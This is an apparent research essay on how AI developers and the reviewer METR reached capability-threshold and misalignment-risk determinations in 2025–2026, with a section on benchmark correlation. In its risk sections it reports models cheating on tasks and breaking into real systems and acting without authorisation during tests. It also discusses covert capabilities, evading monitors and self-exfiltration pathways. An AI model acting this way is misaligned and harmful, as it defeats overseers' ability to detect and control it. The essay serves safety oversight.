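Some of the other evidence on ChatGPT agent had no bearing on the designation. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, general methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and that all seven were fixed. This work was useful, but the model would still have been designated High if the institute had found no attacks.

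In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI designated High for cybersecurity. The company again said that it lacked definitive evidence but couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its main tests were hacking puzzles, attempts to exploit known flaws in real web software, and simulated attacks on networks. OpenAI had earlier described strong results on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. If all three were necessary, a poor result on any one would have kept the model below High, so each was decisive. This is a counterexample to the idea that a single finding decides these determinations, though a model that is good at one kind of hacking is probably good at the others too.

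In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The model had done markedly better than earlier models on the harder exercises in a set of hacking challenges, and this improvement seems to have been decisive for the alert. Google judged that a revision in the following months might reach the critical level, and it sped up work on protections.

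In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the companies acted as though a model had crossed a threshold because they couldn't show that it hadn't. The burden of proof would have predicted these decisions better than individual scores. For automated AI research, doubts also grew from 2025 to 2026, but Anthropic kept concluding that its models were below the threshold.

### Automated research as the tests ran out

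The same May 2025 system card's determination on automated research for Opus 4 had much firmer support than the later ones. It used the old threshold, which was automating an entry-level researcher's work. Some results were impressive. The model made one piece of low-level code run about 73 times faster, a record for that test, and in one attempt it trained a simulated four-legged robot past the target.

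It fell short on most of the others. It made a small language-model training program about 3 times faster on average, compared with 4 times for an expert (Mythos Preview reached 52 times within a year). A compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, against a target of 90%. Its weighted average on a suite of scaled-down research projects was 0.355, and Anthropic had said in advance that it could rule the ability out if the score was below 0.6. Four researchers each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague.

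Anthropic gave both the researchers' opinions and the low scores as its reasons, and no single finding was clearly decisive. If the researchers had been more impressed, the scores would still have been well below the thresholds. If the suite of research projects had gone well, Anthropic would have looked more closely, but it would still have had the researchers' opinions and the other tests. Because of this other evidence, the conclusion could hold despite a problem with the suite, on which Opus 4 scored lower than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the setup to the older model.

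By February 2026 the argument was weaker. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research. One of its main objections was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. After Anthropic proposed changes to its report, METR wrote an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and still judged the support inadequate.

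METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. Different evidence was decisive for each organisation, so an outside reviewer's agreement with a determination is weak evidence that the developer's reasons were good.

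METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, and so had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before that point. This objection became important later.

The Mythos Preview decision in April rested mostly on the impressions of staff who had used the model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise.

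METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and Anthropic had shared a small amount of further evidence that pointed the same way. When a test gives no upper limit on a model's capability, an evaluator needs another reason to think the model isn't far more capable than the tasks show. Here, the trend provided much of that reason. If METR had found the model well above trend, it would have had little support for its conclusion except the mistakes it had seen the model make.

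Trends are an awkward basis for this decision because the danger is that AI progress will speed up. If the trend is getting steeper, a model that is on trend today gives no assurance about the next one. METR acknowledged the limits of its evaluation and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

METR got more information for Claude Mythos 5.1, but most of it came from Anthropic. In its summary of 1 September, METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of an Anthropic team as primary evidence, along with background knowledge about trends and earlier models. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests, including a research task and a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and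 edit the text before METR approved it.

If Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, Anthropic's own assessment and METR's would probably both be wrong. A system card that contains both therefore provides less evidence than two independent assessments would. None of this suggests that METR's judgement was wrong.

Comparing a model with an earlier one can save even more work. Anthropic introduced the framework evaluations in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 by saying that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. If that's true, much of the reasoning about Fable 5 also applies to Opus 5. But the Opus 5 determination then depends on the earlier one, so any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over too.

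METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5 depended on several findings. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), evaluators measured what the model could do, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist meant to show that the measurements weren't misleading. A low test score is reassuring only if the model was really trying, so evidence that it had held back would have undermined the whole assessment. Unfavorable checklist answers would also have undermined it, to a lesser extent, although METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust.

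### The factor of two

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low for the models it had in July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this conclusion than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Much of the determination now depended on the doubling test, which relied on an estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research.

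The public version of Anthropic's report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

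If that indicator had been less than 2% higher, it would have supported the opposite statement. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

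METR published that review alongside a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

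The threshold of two falls inside that interval, and the estimate also depended on how METR did the analysis:

- Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, METR suggested, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.
- Counting recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out.

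An analyst could keep a result on their preferred side of the threshold by making defensible choices. Any threshold set at an exact number has this weakness, and it's worse when the company that must apply the threshold also chooses the analysis.

The other half of the test concerns AI's part in the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. In April, by contrast, the people behind Anthropic's recent gains had said that AI contributed little to them. A "yes" based on observed progress requires both the speed and AI's contribution, so both findings are decisive.

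Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted material, thought that the evidence was enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She also worked out how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If *c* is the normal growth rate from computing power and *s* the normal growth rate from software, and only software speeds up, then doubling the total requires software to improve faster by a factor of

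$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

If the two normally contribute equally, software progress has to triple. If computing power contributes half as much as software, the factor is 2.5.

Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes a speed-up of two to three times, which would need four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so she puts the increase needed now at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. Both numbers are rough, and such self-reports have the weaknesses that METR had pointed out in its review of the Opus 4.6 survey.

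Still, the calculation shows why staff judgement could be a poor guide to this threshold. A model could multiply researchers' output many times without being able to replace a senior scientist. The April decision rested on whether the model seemed close to replacing one, and staff could keep answering "no" while the company moved towards the threshold through increased output.

Early in November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it declared the threshold met. As its policy allows, it based this on its expectations and overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

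Anthropic's forecast for its next models decided the determination. If every measurement of current models had come out somewhat lower, Anthropic could still have given the same answer, provided the forecast stayed the same. It is harder to judge what the company would have answered if it had expected no further acceleration. It would have had to rely on an observed rate close to two, which in August it had been unwilling to call a doubling. METR had access to forecasts of a future model's results, but the public can't see them. Anthropic also didn't explain which forecast or result had changed between the two filings. METR's investigation came out five days before the second filing, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the company.

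### Which findings recur

| Determination | Answer | What carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Treated as crossed | Failure to rule it out, with three results contributing |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, automated research, May 2025 | Not crossed | No single finding |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks, 2025 | Alert only | Better results on hard exercises, and concern about later versions |
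| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Treated as High | Failure to rule it out, with no test singled out |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks, February 2026 | Treated as High | Failure to rule it out after strong results on three kinds of test |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, automated research, February 2026 | Not crossed | Probably staff judgement, though the record is incomplete |
| Anthropic, July models, automated research, August 2026 | Not crossed | An estimated speed-up just below two |
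| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Crossed | Expected progress |

The most common deciding factor in these cases was failure to rule out a capability, which decided three of the four positive determinations. The human trial was important for Opus 4, but it was one of three results that distinguished the model from Sonnet 4. Almost all the cases include a comparison with earlier models, usually to support another finding.

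In automated research, the evidence that decided Anthropic's determinations changed from test scores to staff judgement, then to an estimated rate of progress and finally to a forecast. This fits the idea that a factor loses its influence once it no longer varies. But Anthropic also rewrote the threshold over the same period, which explains some of the change. Eight decisions are too few to separate these explanations, let alone estimate each factor's weight. Only three companies made them, and Anthropic, whose reasoning may not be typical, made five.

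The stated reasons also come from the companies that made the decisions, and a company may give the reason that is easiest to explain or defend in public even if others mattered more in private. The August report is the clearest example, because Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below two but wrote privately that it might be above two. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect that the decision was so close.

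METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR might have reached the same conclusion from the private evidence even if the public benchmark figure had been 1.4 instead of 1.9, but readers of the public version can't tell whether it would have.

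## What carries the overall risk conclusions

A capability determination establishes only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The rating in a risk report also depends on whether the model would try to do harm and whether anyone would stop it. A model above the threshold can therefore still get a low rating if the developer can show that it is well behaved or well contained.

These ratings are hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic did at least clearly structure the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, so readers can ask which claims matter most.

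### Eight claims and one rating

The section covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions deliberately, not by honest mistake. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research, poisoned training data for later models, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference in government decisions.

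Anthropic calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that testing ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic then makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that staff use to evaluate and control them.
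2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. The company is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The list of eight pathways is good enough.
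8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low.

They fit together as a sum:

$$R = \sum_{k} p_k\,h_k\,u_k + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Here *k* runs over the three kinds of naturally arising misalignment (known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent). For each kind, *p* is the probability that it occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that isn't prevented. *R*<sub>other</sub> is the risk from pathways missing from the list, and *R*<sub>engineered</sub> is the risk from deliberate tampering. Anthropic describes the three products in words, not numbers.

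| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm: low (claim 4) | See left | Low (claim 5) |

The total risk is low only if every term in the sum is low. Each term is a product of factors, so one very small factor is enough to make it low. For example, known misalignment is common, but Anthropic thinks that it does little harm and that staff would probably catch anything worse.

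Much of the rest of the assessment depends on the claim about covert capabilities, although the formula doesn't include it. Anthropic often argues that it has looked for severe misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a model is severely misaligned, and that the company's tests would catch 95% of such models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If such models could hide well enough that the tests would catch only 20% of them, the same clean result would leave the chance at about 8%.

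Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's evidence that they don't is mostly that they are bad at the necessary skills, such as disguising what they do or doing complex reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right for now, but he points out that this evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as tests.

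### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April 2026, it called the equivalent risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In three of these incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of that case when it published the risk report. Anthropic's confidence had also fallen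 after a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that followed a series of failures at OpenAI.

Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The incidents therefore decided the change in the rating, although none of the eight claims is directly about them. This seems sensible, because a company whose reasoning didn't lead it to expect a failure should trust that reasoning less, even if it can't say which step was wrong. But an outsider can't tell how many more surprises would raise the rating to "medium".

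Mowshowitz objects that the total risk could never have been "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic may be using the words loosely, but then it's hard to know what the move from "very low" to "low" means. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", partly because he doubts claim 7. He argues that if a company lists eight threats and prepares an answer to each, that is weak evidence about how it would cope with a threat it hadn't thought of.

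### Why METR leaned towards agreeing

METR reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

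Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

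The most serious criticism was a lack of confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. If a company would probably have concluded that the risk was "low" either way, outsiders learn very little from that conclusion.

The models' limited capability looks decisive for METR's agreement that the risk was low. If Jurkovic and colleagues had thought the models highly capable, they would have had to rely on the safeguards and alignment training, which they didn't find convincing. They might not have called the risk high, but it's hard to see how they could have agreed that it was low. The capability evidence was also incomplete, because METR's tests in June hadn't been hard enough to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

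### The two earlier reviews

METR had reviewed two previous versions of this argument. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

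METR's doubts were mainly about alignment. It thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 had learned to recognise tests, or to pursue bad aims without mentioning them in its written reasoning. These doubts only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's "very limited capabilities". METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, but that this was still far below what a model would need to pose a sabotage risk.

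METR also asked Anthropic which evidence was critical to the conclusion, essentially asking for the reversal test. Anthropic's later concession about covert capabilities partly answers that question.

By March 2026 the margin was less clear. Anthropic made four claims about Opus 4.6, and METR accepted three in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It was "uncertain" about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected that the model could tell many of the test scenarios were artificial. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in quite the same way.

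The capability evidence had weakened too. METR called an upper limit on the model's ability to work independently "critical" for assessing the risk, but found very little evidence for one. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR would criticise again in its May review of the automated-research argument. In the final count, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

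METR still agreed that the risk was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

That reassurance now looks weaker. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, two months before METR's review. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate. But a lack of known incidents doesn't show that none occurred, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

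| | 2025 pilot | Opus 4.6, March 2026 | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Anthropic's main capability claim | Unreliable on long, complex tasks | Limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning | Strong covert capabilities unlikely |
| METR's view of the rating | Agreed | Agreed | Leaned towards agreeing |
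| What METR relied on | Very limited capabilities, experience with earlier models | Limits on capability, with added confidence from weeks of public use | Mainly limited capabilities |

So METR agreed all three times partly because the models' capabilities were limited, most clearly in 2025 and October 2026. But the claim about limited capability has become narrower. In 2025 Anthropic could say that its model was unreliable at long tasks in general. By August 2026 the claim was only that the models were probably bad at evading oversight. This change may partly reflect clearer thinking about which abilities matter, but the broader claim would also have been much harder to defend for newer models.

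### What happens when a claim fails

An invented example shows why one claim can matter so much more than the others. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: a model capable of causing one (probability 0.01), a harmful tendency (0.3) and a failure of the safeguards (0.5). If these are independent, the risk is

$$0.01 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.0015$$

Now suppose that a claim turns out to be worthless, so that its probability has to be set to 1.

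| Claim lost | Risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | |
| Safeguards | 0.003 | 2 times |
| Tendency | 0.005 | 3.3 times |
| Safeguards and tendency | 0.01 | 6.7 times |
| Capability | 0.15 | 100 times |

Losing the capability claim raises the risk much more than losing the other two together, because capability's number is furthest below 1 and so provides most of the reduction. Doubling any of the three numbers has the same effect, which is to double the risk.

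If models became capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards would have to fail far less often to keep the risk at 0.0015. With capability at 1 and tendency still at 0.3, their failure rate would have to fall from the example's 50% to 0.5%, a hundredfold reduction.

Multiplying the three numbers is only valid if each one takes the others into account. The correct formula is

$$P(C)\times P(T\mid C)\times P(F\mid C,T)$$

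where *C* is capability, *T* tendency and *F* safeguard failure, and the bar means "given". The last term is the chance that safeguards fail against a model that is both capable and inclined to do harm. A developer who measures how often safeguards fail against ordinary models will probably get too low a number, because a model able to cause a catastrophe is also likely to be better at getting past them.

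If each of the three separate estimates is right but the failures all tend to happen together, the risk could be as high as 0.01, which is the smallest of the three numbers and nearly seven times the original answer. But a shared cause of failure can't push the risk above 0.01 unless the capability estimate is also wrong.

Anthropic's argument has this problem in at least two places. One is the claim that the company is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. If such misalignment exists, the tests have already missed it, and whatever let the model pass them might also help it evade the monitoring. Mowshowitz rejects the claim for roughly this reason. Anthropic has allowed for some of the difficulty by saying only "somewhat likely".

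The other is the argument that a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. A monitor with a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of catching at least one out of 30. But if all 30 attempts happen in the same blind spot, it catches none.

### Can the argument survive losing a layer?

One reply is that Anthropic never meant the whole conclusion to rest on any one claim. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) treated its general claims as reassuring but not sufficient on their own, and also assessed each pathway separately. If the model's alignment is worse than it looks, monitoring may catch the problem, and even if monitoring fails, the model may not be able to do much damage. In the invented example, the risk stays at or below 1% even when both the tendency and safeguard claims fail.

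Some evidence supports this reply. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad motives out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and METR still had doubts about hidden reasoning, but both still concluded that the risk was very low. The conclusion for Opus 4.6 also held despite METR's uncertainty about whether the model could hide its goals.

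The incidents of summer 2026 were a harder case because several layers failed at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, as is standard, and it found the first three break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts.

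None of this led to a catastrophe, but it's unclear which layer prevented one. The models may have been incapable of doing anything much worse, or they may not have been inclined to, since they were trying to finish an exercise they had been told was a simulation. The tests also had weaker protections than ordinary use, where the same combination of failures should be less likely.

All of these cases involve losing layers other than capability. The argument has yet to face a model that METR considers capable of causing a catastrophe, and it probably wouldn't lose only one layer if that happened. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

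- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

None of the four reasons supports "very unlikely" alone, so that conclusion depends on their being at least partly independent. But the reasons based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that staff would have noticed severe misalignment, and the one based on experiments partly does too. If the models were good at hiding it, all three would weaken together. That would leave mainly the argument from how the models were trained, which Anthropic thinks makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

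## How far the measurements repeat one another

Most of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that hidden misalignment is very unlikely rest on the same assumption, so they overlap. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, can overlap too. Researchers can measure how much they overlap because public leaderboards list many models' scores on the same tests. If a model's score on one test largely predicts its score on the next, a long table of results may hold much less information than it seems to.

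### One score behind many tests

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If there were ten tests, the first component would account for all of the variation if they were copies of the same test, and little more than a tenth if they were unrelated.

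In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan and colleagues described language models' abilities with a few such components and used those components to predict performance on other tasks. Later analyses with newer models have mostly found that the first component is very large.

Epoch AI goes furthest in treating ability as one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, the index assumes that a model's expected score is

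$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how steeply scores rise with capability. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), concedes that capability probably depends on a range of skills, but finds that the single number predicts benchmark scores well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the raw scores behind the index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its twelve largest weights were all positive and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component was close to a plain average.

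Other analyses found larger shares. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot of a public leaderboard taken in July 2026. The snapshot covered 421 model configurations (one model at different effort settings counts more than once), and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard operator. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed five well-known tests of knowledge, maths, science and coding, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) analysed a much longer list of metrics.

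| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the main component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 metrics | 80% (9% expected by chance) |
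| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, partly because they depend on which tests are included. A more varied set of tests will usually give a smaller first component. Epoch's data included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Zhu excluded the leaderboard's only benchmark with images from the main analysis, because requiring it would have cut the complete cases from 96 to at most 66.

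Pairs of benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so models' ranks on a coding test predict their ranks on a maths test almost as well as they predict their ranks on another coding test.

By one common measure, if every pair among *n* tests has a correlation of *r*, together they carry as much information as

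$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r^2}$$

unrelated tests. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, which makes the twelve benchmarks worth about 1.5 unrelated ones. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. If those correlated as strongly as Zhu's twelve, they would be worth about 1.6. However long the list, the count can never exceed 1/*r*².

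Having 212 benchmarks is still useful, because averaging many tests of the same ability evens out the quirks of each one and gives a more precise estimate. But extra tests don't correct for a weakness they all share.

### What the main score leaves out

The formula treats all variation as equally important, but in a safety assessment some variation matters more. A small leftover component could show whether a model can design a pathogen.

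There is some evidence that the variation in models' results that a single score leaves unexplained is more than measurement error. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, predictions from a single score were off by about three times the typical measurement error. The unexplained variation was spread over many small components, with no clear second ability among them.

Zhu also tested this question by prediction, using the four of the twelve benchmarks that stood in for paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu held out each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three separate scores explained 81%. That gain is small but probably not due to chance, although it reversed under another family of statistical models that predicted the scores less well overall. The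 data still had only one factor by a standard counting rule. Zhu's explanation is that the rule is strict, especially with 96 cases, and that predictions can improve slightly even when no second factor is large enough to meet it.

The number of factors also depends on the counting rule. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors across 27 tasks and another that found eight across 44 benchmarks. A finding of "one factor" therefore depends on the method as well as on what models can do.

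Even two nearly identical summary scores can lead to different decisions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* replaced its capability scale with another that ranked the models almost the same way (a correlation of 0.97). The new scale put the four strongest models much closer together, and 30% of the study's verdicts changed. A capability determination could change in the same way, because it depends on which side of a threshold a model falls and not just on its rank.

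Epoch's second component was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively bad at understanding video and at the hardest maths. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the component's name, "Claudiness". Those Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may since have faded.

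Epoch suggests two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so raising it improves all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. Epoch considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at maths as a by-product.

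The difference between a deep and a contingent world matters to anyone who wants to shorten a list of safety tests. In a deep world, a general score should continue to predict performance on a biology test. In a contingent world, it predicts that performance only while developers keep training for all skills together. A developer that instead trained a model heavily on virology could raise its virology score with little change in its other scores.

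### Old models make tests look more alike

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score lower than a model from 2025 on nearly any test, which raises the correlations between all the tests. Epoch gives this as a main limitation of its figures.

In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the tests' shared variation from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty range included no drop. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard. According to Zhu, this reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

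A developer making a determination usually compares its new model with a few recent ones, which differ much less than the models on a leaderboard do. If two tests have a correlation of *r* across all models, and the models under comparison have only a fraction *u* of the full spread on one test, the correlation among them becomes

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. With *r* at 0.79 and half the spread, the result is 0.54. Tests that look interchangeable on a leaderboard can therefore disagree quite often about which of two recent models is stronger.

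### Tasks that need judgement

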